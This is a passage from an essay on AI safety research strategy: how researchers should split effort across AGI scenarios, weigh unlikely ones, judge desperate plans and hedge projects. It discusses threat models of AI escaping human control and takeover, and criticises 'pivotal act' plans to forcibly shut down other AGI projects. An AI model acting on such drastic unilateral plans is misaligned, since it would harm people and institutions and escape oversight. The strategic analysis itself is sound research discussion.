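The number of people who believe in a scenario may have little to do with the number who should work on it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 researchers give a scenario 80% and the other 970 give it 10%. The average is 12.1%, which would justify about 121 people if returns are logarithmic and progress is equally valuable in every scenario. If researchers work only on scenarios they believe in, only the 30 will work on this one, and if all 1,000 gave it 12.1%, nobody would. Leaving the work to believers therefore assigns about the right number of people only if researchers disagree by roughly the right amount.

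The alternative is for some people to fill gaps deliberately by working on neglected scenarios they doubt. In the earlier example, with ninety people on one scenario and four on another, about five of the ninety should have moved. Without coordination, all ninety might notice the gap and move, or each might stay because they assume others will move.

If they really couldn't communicate, each could move with a probability of one in 18. On average five would move, and the number would be between three and seven about three times in four. But this ignores who would be good at the new work. It's better for people to announce that they're thinking of moving, starting with those who would lose least by it, and to count again after each move. Too many people moving is not yet much of a worry for brain-like AGI, since so few people besides Byrnes work on it, but a popular post about a neglected scenario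 could easily prompt twenty readers to move when only two are needed.

It seems better by default for researchers to work on the scenarios they believe in, with some doubters filling the gaps this leaves. Those doubters should mostly be people like Nora in the second example, whose skills are scarce in the new area and common in the old one. Their skills matter more than how strongly they doubt the scenario, as long as they've already used a sensible probability to decide that it needs more people.

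A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued in a 2022 forum comment that nobody knows in advance which lines of alignment research will succeed, so many people have to make bets that will probably fail. Ideally, hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, and then much of the field would switch to whichever had worked best. The commenter complained that nearly all full-time alignment researchers were instead making unrealistically optimistic assumptions, for instance that an AI's good behaviour would carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do, or that the first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future would be safe by default.

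This argument mainly supports working on unlikely approaches, and only partly supports planning for unlikely scenarios. MIRI wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a lot in the world MIRI expected. It thought the field was doing too much research that was more likely to succeed but could only help in a world MIRI considered improbable. An approach with a 5% chance of working in a scenario that is 90% likely has the same overall chance of helping, 4.5%, as an approach with a 90% chance of working in a scenario that is 5% likely. But people can often see when the first approach starts to work and join in, whereas the second may look equally promising whether or not its scenario will happen. The commenter still wanted some effort on both.

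Most of the researchers in question presumably thought their assumptions were realistic and that they were working on the likeliest scenario. If so, the crowding MIRI complained about is what you'd expect when people choose their work according to their beliefs. An optimist who accepts this diagnosis has a reason to do some of the work MIRI wants without sharing its pessimism, because if nearly everyone is relying on the same assumption, few are preparing for the scenario in which it fails.

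### Whether a sceptic can do good work

In another forum discussion, people considered whether someone who doubts that AI is dangerous should still work on AI risk because it is neglected and the stakes are high. One participant found it hard to imagine such a person doing really good research, but found donating or working as an engineer more reasonable. The participant admitted that they might be less suited to "grim determination" than most people.

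The history of science gives some reason to be more hopeful. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) describes what philosophers call the problem of innovation. If scientists should work only on well-supported theories, a new theory can never get the work that might earn it support. To solve this problem, Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. The distinction fits Copernicus, who had to choose between the old system of astronomy and his own, which was far from finished. On one interpretation that Fischer discusses, Copernicus judged that the old system was unlikely to become both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better. His dispute with his contemporaries was mostly about which system had more promise.

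*Rationally warranted promise* adopts a definition of pursuit that includes stating an idea precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them, but explicitly leaves out believing the idea or even thinking it probable. Most research on an AI scenario consists of such work, and its results usually have the form "if AGI is brain-like, this way of training it will fail". Nora can be 95% sure of that claim while giving brain-like AGI only a 10% chance. The low probability makes her work less likely to matter, but it doesn't make the claim false.

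The difficulty comes earlier, when she chooses which questions to ask. Readers of Kitcher's work on the division of labour have pointed out that belief sometimes makes little difference to what a scientist does. Chemists on both sides of the phlogiston dispute may have wanted the same experiments, because those could tell the theories apart. But a geologist who suspects that volcanoes killed the dinosaurs will often dig in different places from one who suspects a meteor. Preparing for an AI scenario is more like choosing where to dig. Someone who has thought for years about how a brain-like AGI would learn probably has a detailed picture of it and notices problems that wouldn't occur to a sceptic new to the subject. The sceptic can close some of this gap by reading and working closely with a believer, but it takes time.

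### Fleisher's entomologist

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* gives the closest philosophical account of a researcher like Nora. Its example is Ellie, an invented entomologist who studies a moth with brightly coloured wings. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. A new hypothesis is that the moths use them to signal to each other. Ellie thinks the old theory is more likely, but she works on the new one because hardly anyone else does. She defends it in print for years and sometimes says outright that it's right, though away from work she admits she doesn't believe it.

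Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude "endorsement". The word is confusing here, because endorsing a scenario has so far meant being glad that other people work on it, whereas Ellie does the work herself. In the terms used for AI scenarios, she is conditioning on the signalling theory and also arguing for it in public. Someone who endorses a theory in Fleisher's sense treats it as a premise in their research, plans projects around it, feels obliged to defend it and sticks with it when contrary evidence turns up. They do all this to help the field find the truth, and it only counts as endorsement if they don't know the theory is false.

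In Kitcher's and Strevens's accounts, ambition draws scientists into neglected areas. Fleisher wants it to be rational for a researcher who cares only about truth to work there too, so the value of endorsing a theory includes how much that researcher would add to its chance of success. Talents, equipment, useful contacts and even enthusiasm all count, because they affect how much someone can add. A sandwich shop next to the laboratory doesn't count, even if a good lunch would improve the research, because it isn't a reason for endorsing a theory by the standards of science. Researchers who are trying to prevent a catastrophe don't have to exclude such reasons. If living near their family would make them more productive, they should count that too.

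On Fleisher's account, the value of endorsing a theory also rises once a scientist has endorsed it, so the endorsement can survive a large drop in the theory's probability. This is reasonable for Ellie, since contrary evidence is sometimes misleading and somebody should check. It suits AI scenarios less well, because if it became clear that LLMs were about to reach AGI, continuing to prepare for brain-like AGI out of loyalty would help nobody.

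A safety researcher should be most reluctant to copy Ellie's habit of asserting the theory. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher answers the charge that this habit is insincere by distinguishing two kinds of assertion. Scientists expect to be believed when they report an experiment, but they expect an argument when they advocate a controversial theory at a conference. Everyone at the conference knows this, so nobody is deceived, and advocating the theory requires only endorsing it. But Fleisher says people should go by their credences when betting, engineering or advising on public policy.

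Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists may properly publish a main result they don't believe, even one that is false and unjustified. They use the physicist William H. Bragg's work in the early twentieth century to argue that successful science has broken the usual rules of assertion, and they think science needs this freedom to do well in the long run. In a popular version for Nautilus, they acknowledge that many people expect researchers to believe what they publish, especially when the findings bear on questions such as whether masks work in a pandemic. Buckwalter disagrees in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*. He thinks researchers should believe certain claims they publish, and that this rule benefits research as a whole despite its drawbacks.

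A medical ethicist objected to Dang and Bright's argument on the grounds that the boundary between scientific papers and public statements is porous, and papers quickly reach ordinary readers. This problem is even bigger in AI safety, where researchers often publish on open forums and government advisers may read the same posts as colleagues do. A policymaker who reads "AGI will be brain-like" won't know that the author gives it a 10% chance. But safety researchers seldom need the freedom that Dang and Bright defend. They can publish the conditional claim, which they do believe, and state the scenario's probability separately.

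### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Even if a sceptic's arguments are as good as a believer's, other people may respond to them differently. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments she ran on this with colleagues in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). They compared people who sincerely disagree with a group to people who play devil's advocate, arguing against the group because someone has asked them to.

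In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose the victim's compensation from eight ranges, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest over $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were pre-programmed. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made the same arguments for it after the experimenter asked them to play devil's advocate.

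Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they'd read, and they considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The exercise seems to have made them more comfortable with their opinion.

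The second experiment tested whether the devil's advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with one of the experimenters' accomplices typing from the same script each time. In one condition the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose real view was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned one, or known to be the same. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even when their real view matched the assigned one, so being asked to argue a view was apparently enough to remove the benefit of dissent.

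Nemeth's article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, but other researchers have found something similar. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others had a member who really disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

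These experiments apply only partly to research. They measured how listeners thought after a short discussion, whereas a researcher's main contribution is the work itself, which may take years. Because the scripts were identical, the experiments also couldn't show whether sincere people come up with better arguments. Nora doubts that AGI will be brain-like, but she sincerely thinks too few people are preparing for it, so she is a real dissenter on that question and not quite a devil's advocate. She'd probably do better to argue for more preparation than to pretend to believe in the scenario.

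The results are more worrying for a manager who wants to assign staff to an unpopular scenario, because colleagues may discount whatever the assigned people say. But Behavioral Scientist's interview with Nemeth, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, includes an example of an assignment that seems to work. After a company has chosen a stock to buy, it requires someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", because taking the other side that seriously changes how the writer thinks. A year of research on a doubted scenario is closer to the memo than to ten minutes of role-play, though nobody seems to have tested this.

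### Motivation and candour

People usually work harder on things they find interesting or important, so the comparison should account for motivation. In the second example, suppose Tom can make 9.5 units of progress on LLMs. If Nora works on brain-like AGI with full energy, the total is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.15, slightly better than the 9 they'd get if she stayed. If doubt makes her half as productive, the total falls to 8.85 and she should stay. Some people stay motivated without believing in the scenario because they enjoy the technical problem or like working where nobody else does. Nora would learn more about her own motivation from trying the work for a few months than from introspection.

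Her doubts may also fade for the wrong reason. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues describe a 2022 study of high-level debating competitions, in which arguing for a position shifted people's beliefs towards it, even though positions were assigned at random and the assignment was no evidence of which side was right. Nora should therefore write down her 10% estimate before she starts and, if it has risen to 30% two years later, check whether she has learned anything that justifies the change.

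She should also tell funders her 10% estimate. Deciding what to fund is much more like betting than like debating at a conference, so even under Fleisher's rules she should state her credence. An application might say, "I think this scenario has about a 10% chance, and I'm applying because one person is working on it." The funder then knows not to count her as another believer and can check the argument from neglect separately. People considering joining her project also deserve to know the estimate before they spend three years on work she expects will never be needed.

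A funder who likes conviction may prefer an applicant who claims an 80% chance that the scenario happens over one who candidly calls it unlikely. If enough funders do this, applicants will learn to exaggerate or to convince themselves. Funders can make honesty easier by asking for two numbers, the chance that the scenario happens and the chance that the project helps if it does. An applicant can then admit that the scenario is unlikely and still express confidence that the project would help.

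Colleagues may also find the attitude a little spineless. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson raises this objection to Fleisher. His example is a philosopher who defends a theory in a talk, then admits over drinks to being only about 40% confident in it. Fleisher replies that it can take courage to stick with a theory that may well be wrong, at some risk to your career, and that admitting your doubts is humility. The objection has more force if the talk gives the impression of certainty, which the speaker can avoid by giving the 40% figure during the talk.

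### Helping without moving

A researcher who decides not to work on the scenario can still help, most simply by funding someone who believes in it. Suppose a believer would make 5 units of progress a year on brain-like AGI but needs $100,000 to work on it full-time. If Nora gives $20,000, she buys 1 unit. To produce that herself, she'd have to spend a sixth of her year on it, even if she could work as efficiently part-time, which is doubtful. But her money only helps if a suitable believer is short of funding. If the shortage is of people, her $20,000 may achieve very little.

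If the people who believe in the scenario lack Nora's knowledge of neuroscience, she might teach them. Teaching three of them could do more to prepare for the scenario than her own research would, and she could go back to working on LLMs afterwards. Teaching would take longer to produce results, so it suits a scenario that is probably a decade away better than one that might arrive next year.

Sceptics can also be useful as reviewers because they don't share the team's assumptions. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three make a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. People often keep backing a losing option, or put even more money into it. Groups did this less when their members had started with different preferences and they also had a devil's advocate. So a devil's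 advocate may help when there is real disagreement in the group to bring out. A team preparing for brain-like AGI could invite someone who doubts the whole idea to its yearly review and ask them to make the case for stopping.

Doubters and believers can also design a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Nora and Tom might agree on something that LLMs should be unable to learn if Tom is right, and then test whether they can learn it. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects and found that the projects are hard to start and finish, but often save time in peer review. Participants also thought that collaborating improved the research, and were keen to do it again. People may be generous about work they struggled to complete, so these last two findings are weaker than they sound. Still, a joint study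 wouldn't require Nora to change fields or pretend to believe anything, and its result might change her 10% estimate or Tom's 60%.

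## How planning around an unlikely scenario goes wrong

Nora gives brain-like AGI a 10% chance, and she'd plan around it only if she calculated that she would do more good there. Other people plan around an unlikely scenario because they've despaired of the likely ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a forum post on 1 April 2022 that this is a terrible way to plan. He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero, and he expected that some readers who agreed would be tempted to reason that if their scheme can't work, everyone will die anyway, so they should act as if it will. This is the pessimist's version of the leverage argument. Some of his objections to it are much better than others.

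### The worlds that survive

Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, people will have kept working on the problem as it really looked, however bad, until something turned out to be unexpectedly easy. They would then have the skills and resources to take advantage of it. Anyone who had bet on one particular piece of luck would probably have bet on the wrong one. Christiano disputes much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, but he accepts this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks that even if alignment turns out to be easy, you'd probably have guessed wrong about what would make it easy.

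Suppose a pessimist gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, made up of twenty different lucky breaks with a probability of 0.5% each. A plan that depends on one of them is useless in 95% of the worlds where humanity survives. General preparation that helps with all twenty is better, even if it does only a tenth as much good in each.

Stating the probability openly doesn't answer this objection, because someone who admits to the 0.5% is still betting on one of twenty possible lucky breaks. But the objection is much weaker against a scenario that makes up a large share of the worlds where work could help. It also applies mainly to individuals, since a field with hundreds of people can prepare for several lucky breaks at once.

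Yudkowsky's description of a surviving world is a guess, since nobody has seen one. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argues that luck could be enough for humanity to survive. He gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. He thinks most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and that a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. If he's right, some surviving worlds will contain many people who planned badly.

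### What MIRI meant by preparing for a miracle

Yudkowsky suggested that people judge their work by how much it raises the log odds of humanity's survival, which he called dying with more "dignity". Every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%. This measure may help a pessimist stay motivated without false hope, but it would be a bad way to choose between scenarios, because the first improvement adds one in a million to the chance of survival and the second adds one in six.

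The date and the tone left many readers unsure whether he was joking. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in a comment that the post was sincere except for a closing exchange about April Fool's Day and the presentation of this attitude as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares endorsed the comment. MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. Of the five who had answered a survey by Bensinger a year earlier, only two gave humanity less than a 5% chance.

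Bensinger also explained that a "miracle" here means a surprise that makes the problem easier than MIRI thinks it is, and that it needn't be wildly improbable. To prepare for one, he recommended clearer thinking, resolving the field's major disagreements, helping machine learning researchers understand the situation, and looking for new approaches to alignment, especially ones that make AI models easier to understand. He also wanted teams that could run excellent experiments if a promising idea appeared.

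Bensinger also recommended thinking about which miracles are relatively plausible, what evidence would show that one was happening, and what people should do in that case. This means conditioning on a scenario without treating it as more likely. A researcher who gives a scenario a 5% chance, says what would change that estimate, and works out how to respond is following his advice.

### One convenient assumption after another

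Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people don't stop at one assumption. They meet an unwelcome fact, decide that they'd be doomed if it were true, and assume it's false. Then they meet another. Consider a researcher who assumes that

- AGI will be brain-like,
- the first such systems will be weak enough to study safely for a few years,
- companies will adopt a safety method that makes their products worse,
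- governments will punish companies that don't.

If each has a 30% chance and they're independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

Someone who still thinks of this as "my 30% scenario" is overestimating its probability by a factor of 37. The last assumption is especially easy to overlook. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) criticises many safety strategies for relying on an idealised government rather than the real one, and cites the US defence department's recent conflict with Anthropic as a reason for doubt.

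The assumptions may not be independent. If the first has a 30% chance and each of the other three has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 15%. The plan's chance of success also depends on whether it needs all of them. Christiano points out that hopes for alignment can be alternatives, and Garfinkel says that different protections can partly substitute for each other. If any one of four independent protections would be enough, and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance of safety is 76%.

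Yudkowsky says that if betting everything on an improbable assumption could ever be justified, you could do it only once. That's a sensible rule of thumb, but the combined probability of the assumptions matters more than how many there are. Three assumptions at 90% leave a 73% chance, which is far better than one assumption at 1%. A researcher who writes down the probabilities and multiplies them can knowingly work on a 0.8% scenario, or more likely decide not to. The objection applies mainly to researchers who have lost track of what they are assuming.

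However, writing down a probability helps only if you estimate it honestly. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), by the forum writer Raemon, describes a test with three fairly junior alignment researchers. Each had to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You without trying anything first. Each concluded that the level was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and usually gave it 70% too. Between them they made nine predictions, one at 60%, and all nine were wrong.

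If those probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of all nine failing would have been about 1 in 38,000. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, it would have been 39%. Three people playing a deliberately counterintuitive game can't show how common this mistake is, and a later group that included more experienced people did better. But the players said aloud that they wouldn't normally have believed their assumptions, and believed them anyway because they needed to. Stating their probabilities openly wasn't enough to protect them. An estimate is more reliable if it's made before anyone needs the scenario to be true.

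### Schemes that look workable

Yudkowsky also distrusts the schemes themselves. He says that a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a complicated, untested field really has zero chance, and that even one that seems certain to him might have only a 50% chance. He compares AI alignment to rocketry, where being wrong about something fundamental usually makes the rocket explode sooner than expected and rarely makes it fly further.

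Taken literally, his rule would exclude nearly all safety research, including work on the most likely scenario. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too quick to dismiss research on a technique because one version of it fails, since later researchers can change the details. It is still reasonable to lower a plan's estimated chance of success to allow for steps the planner has missed. A plan with eight steps that each have a 90% chance of working looks 43% likely to succeed, but if the planner has overlooked two more steps with a 50% chance each, the real figure is 11%.

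This applies just as much to a researcher who is candid about how unlikely the scenario is. The discount should also be larger for work on brain-like AGI than for work on LLMs, because people can test LLM work on today's models. If you should divide the estimate for LLM work by two and the estimate for brain-like AGI work by ten, the brain-like AGI work loses four-fifths of its apparent advantage.

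### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish answered Yudkowsky within weeks in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He agreed with most of the strategy but found talk of dying demotivating, and proposed an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still win you a game you're losing. If you'll lose next turn unless you draw one of four outs from the forty cards left in your deck, you have a 10% chance of drawing one. You should play as if one is coming, without believing that it will, because your choices make no difference otherwise.

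Ladish denies that this justifies what Yudkowsky calls comfortable improbabilities. He says that if you have no outs, you should look for some rather than pretend the nearest thing to one will work. He distinguishes between assuming the world is conveniently easy and working on something that has to succeed for humanity to survive. Any plan that works will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it's legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely.

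Suppose every good outcome requires both AI that people can steer and an international agreement that has only a 10% chance. The low chance of an agreement reduces the value of all projects on steering AI by the same proportion, so it's no reason to prefer one of them to another. *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, an essay from the newsletter AI Prospects, similarly argues that if good futures require solutions to several unprecedented problems, realistic planning has to include those solutions. But this reasoning fails if the agreement isn't actually required, because a project that would help without it doesn't lose 90% of its value. People can easily assume the agreement is required when it's part of the only route to a good outcome they've thought of.

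Several commenters objected to the card-game comparison because a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but outside games nobody knows all their outs (the ways they could still win). Something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs you can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. One commenter added that if your real hope is that the next few turns go better than you expect, you should play well in general. Another preferred the advice to tidy up your code when you don't know where the bugs are. A third pointed out that in a game any win beats any loss, whereas in life a drastic action might be worth taking for a 2% improvement in humanity's chances but not for 0.02%.

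Ladish conceded that outs are very hard to find and that he didn't know of any, though he was working on things they might require. He still expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, somebody will have found an out and played to it. He worried that constant pessimism stops people from looking.

TsviBT's August 2026 *FAQ* uses the expression with the odds attached. It defends work on reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of future children, in the hope that a generation of exceptionally intelligent people could solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction. TsviBT admits that the work would be almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already, and its arrival is fatal unless somebody has solved the problem first. Bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 would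 then reduce the risk of extinction by

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

At 10% a year the gain is about 1 point. At 20%, which some people would now consider cautious, it falls to about 0.01 points. The calculation also assumes that the project saves a full ten years and that the clever generation succeeds, so the gain is smaller for anyone who doubts either. There are many assumptions, but a critic can see each one and change the numbers.

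### Assuming the worst instead

Yudkowsky objects to assuming that things are better than they look. Christiano designs for the worst case. He thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from worlds where the problem is easier, but his methods should work there too.

If the four earlier assumptions, at 30% each, are all bad news, the chance that all four hold is still only 0.8%. But a method that works when all four hold should also work when only some or none of them do, so it is useful outside that 0.8% too. A method that relies on four pieces of good news fails if any one of them is missing.

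People also have less motive to deceive themselves into pessimism, because a pessimistic assumption usually gives them more to do, while an optimistic one makes an unworkable plan look workable. A pessimist can still be too attached to a scenario, for instance because it makes their work seem more important. Assuming the worst also risks setting yourself an impossible problem, and the resulting method may be too expensive for companies to use.

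This asymmetry holds for safety methods but largely disappears for political action. If you assume that catastrophe is close, drastic measures look justified, and they can do a lot of harm if you're wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) expects AI to develop much as earlier technologies did, and argues that in that case, drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. Even if you don't share that expectation, the case for such an intervention has to account for the harm it would do if the paper is right.

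### Plans that do damage when the scenario is false

Most research on a scenario that never happens wastes only time and money. But Yudkowsky warns that desperate schemes are usually worse than useless, partly because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying everyone is doomed otherwise.

Suppose a group gives a 10% chance to AI escaping human control within a year, and considers an all-out campaign for governments to seize the leading AI companies. If the group is right, the campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If it's wrong, officials stop listening to safety researchers and the chance rises by 1 point. The expected benefit is

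0.10 × 5 − 0.90 × 1 = −0.4 points.

The campaign is worthwhile only if the scenario's probability is above about 17%. Someone who forgets the second term will think it's worth +0.5 points. Someone whose estimate has drifted from 10% to 40% will think it's worth +1.4. If the research were harmless, an inflated probability would only waste some years, but here it makes a damaging plan look good.

Spreading people across scenarios works well for research, but it can make this worse. In a simple example, exactly one of ten scenarios is true, and ten groups each carry out a plan like this for a different one. The plan for the true scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and the other nine plans raise it by 1 point each. If the effects add up, the groups together make catastrophe 4 points more likely, whichever scenario is true. Ten harmless research projects with the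 same potential benefit would have made it 5 points less likely.

A few reckless people are enough to cause serious harm. One of Ladish's critics remarked that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If thirty people independently consider a harmful plan and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it's a good idea, there's a 79% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, which is only mildly reassuring.

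Some plans cause harm long before anyone knows whether the scenario they assume is true. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch describes people who think the best or only way to reduce the risk is for a company with safe AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. Critch thinks the arguments for this are flawed and that the idea harms the institutions that adopt it. Christiano adds that a company with enough power to do this could also dictate terms to governments, which would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Governments could react before the company builds AGI.

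People need not avoid every risky plan. A forum post on AI governance argues for accepting more risk if AGI may arrive soon, for example by funding an essential organisation whose founders are good but not ideal. If the organisation fails, the main loss is probably money. A critic of the post worried that such gambles look good only to people who are overconfident about when AGI will arrive. It is useful to ask how much worse a gamble would make things if those people were wrong about the timing.

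### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can start by asking the researcher to list everything that has to be true for the project to help, and to give each item a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. If the list doubles in length during the conversation, the researcher's original estimate was probably too high. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they'd do if those were wrong.

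It's a bad sign if nobody will state a probability for the scenario. Some people have good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but they can still make predictions that could prove them wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't quantify its probabilities, but it tries to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. A researcher who offers neither a number nor a prediction is asking the reviewer to take the scenario on trust. A probability that has risen since the project began also needs an explanation.

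Reviewers should be suspicious when the scenario calls for exactly the work the researcher already likes doing. Karnofsky suspects the belief that only a miracle can save humanity is partly self-serving, because it suits people who would rather pursue brilliant ideas than deal with regulators and public relations. Existing skills are a legitimate reason to choose a project, but they don't make the scenario more likely. Raemon noticed a related mistake when he played puzzle games. He would spend a long time on the parts that were easy to manipulate, then find that they had nothing to do with winning. Working backwards from the goal was often faster.

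Finally, the reviewer should ask what happens if the scenario is false. "We'll have wasted two years" is a good answer if it's true, but "Then we're doomed anyway" is a bad one because it treats every other world as worthless. Suppose a scheme would certainly save humanity in a scenario with a 1% probability, and humanity has a 5% chance of surviving otherwise. About five-sixths of humanity's total chance of survival then comes from worlds where the scenario is false. If the scheme lowers the 5% to 4%, that loss cancels out nearly all of its possible benefit.

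## Choosing a project, hedging it and deciding when to change course

Of two projects on the same unlikely scenario, one may be much more useful than the other if the scenario never happens. Suppose someone who gives brain-like AGI a 10% chance is choosing between two projects. One is to design a scoring rule for such a system, which would be useless for anything else. The other is to study how an AI's goals change when it keeps learning after release. That would help less with brain-like AGI, but developers could also apply the results to LLMs that keep learning.

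| Project | Value if AGI is brain-like | Value if it isn't | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Study of changing goals | 6 | 2 | 2.4 |

The study is the better choice unless the probability p of brain-like AGI is above one third, the point at which 10p = 6p + 2(1 − p).

The 2 is the hard number to get right. It should include only what nobody else would have done, so a hedge into a crowded area can be worth very little. Hundreds of people are already looking for projects in the area that includes work that helps with LLMs. If somebody else would probably produce the same results within a year, the 2 might really be 0.2. The study's expected value is then 0.78, and the researcher should design the scoring rule instead.

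*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, makes the same point. It advises researchers without a fixed goal to start in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view rather than on a single theory of how the work will help. Its examples include how models reason through problems and real cases of deception by released models. It leaves out very small models and models deliberately built to misbehave, because their quirks may not carry over to the systems people care about. Work on a scenario with no real examples yet can't meet this standard, so it needs a stronger argument for why the results would apply.

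Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI strategy, recommends judging a plan across several scenarios, since most plans will work in some and fail in others. It also warns against considering each uncertainty separately. For example, someone might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but prefer five if alignment turns out to be easy. One study that the group reviews had 14 uncertain features and more than 15 million combinations, but someone choosing a project needs only the few combinations that would change the project's score.

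### One specialist or half of two

A field should prepare for several scenarios, but each researcher should usually specialise in one. Suppose ten researchers each have five years, there are two scenarios to prepare for, and each takes a year to learn. If everyone works on both, each person spends two years learning and has 18 months left for each scenario, so the field gets 15 years of productive work on each. If five people specialise in each, the field gets 20 years on each, a third more, and is just as diversified.

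For the same reason, setting aside a small, permanent share of your time for an unlikely scenario will rarely produce useful work on it. It can still be worthwhile, because you may learn that you should be working on something else.

### What a three-month trial is worth

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates the value of information for many of its grants. Its example of the idea is parents who have their children look after someone else's dog for a weekend before agreeing to get one. The weekend is useful only if the parents might still decide against a dog.

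Nora, who gives brain-like AGI a 10% chance, could try the work for three months. Suppose her present work is worth 1 unit a month and she has 60 months left in which it will matter. She thinks there's a 30% chance that she'd be good at the new work, which would then be worth 2 units a month, and a 70% chance that she'd be mediocre and it would be worth 0.5. (These figures already allow for the scenario's low probability.) If she switched without a trial, she could expect

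0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 units a month.

That's slightly less than she produces now, so without more information she should stay where she is and produce 60 units.

Now suppose a trial would go well 80% of the time if she'd be good at the work and 30% of the time if she'd be mediocre. The chance that it goes well is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If it does, the chance that she's good at the work rises to 0.24/0.45, or 53%, and the new work is worth 1.3 units a month on average. If it goes badly, the chance falls to 11% and she returns to her old job. Even if the trial itself produces nothing useful, she can expect

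57 × (0.45 × 1.3 + 0.55 × 1) ≈ 64.7 units.

The trial costs her three months and still leaves her nearly five months' work better off, although it's quite an unreliable test.

With these numbers, the trial is worth the time it takes only if she has more than about 25 months left. Counting from December 2026, that is roughly until the end of 2028. Someone who expects their work to stop mattering before then would do better to skip the trial and choose based on what they already know.

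Whether Nora should try the work also depends on whether she can go back. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* treats a move into the field as a gamble. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer with six months of savings, who loses money and momentum with every month out of work. If Nora needed two months to find another job after a bad trial, she'd still come out ahead, with about 63.6 units, but if she needed nine, she'd have been better off not trying. A leave of absence is therefore much better than resigning.

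A trial that can't change the decision is a waste of time. If Nora thought there was only a 5% chance that she'd be good at the work, a successful trial would raise it to 12%. The new work would still be worth only about 0.7 units a month, so she'd go back to her old job whatever happened. She also can't learn much in three months about whether AGI will be brain-like, so her 10% estimate should stay roughly the same however well the trial goes.

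The trial needs an end date. Google DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and suggests talking to someone outside the project at the end. It allows one extension, also with a fixed end. Two weeks seems too short for learning a new subject, and the team says the right length varies. DeepMind's team also describes a looser approach by Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic. Researchers there spent a month or two on the vague question of what an AI's "Assistant" character is, and eventually found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent it. But Lindsey's team was among the first to look inside new models, where there was plenty to find.

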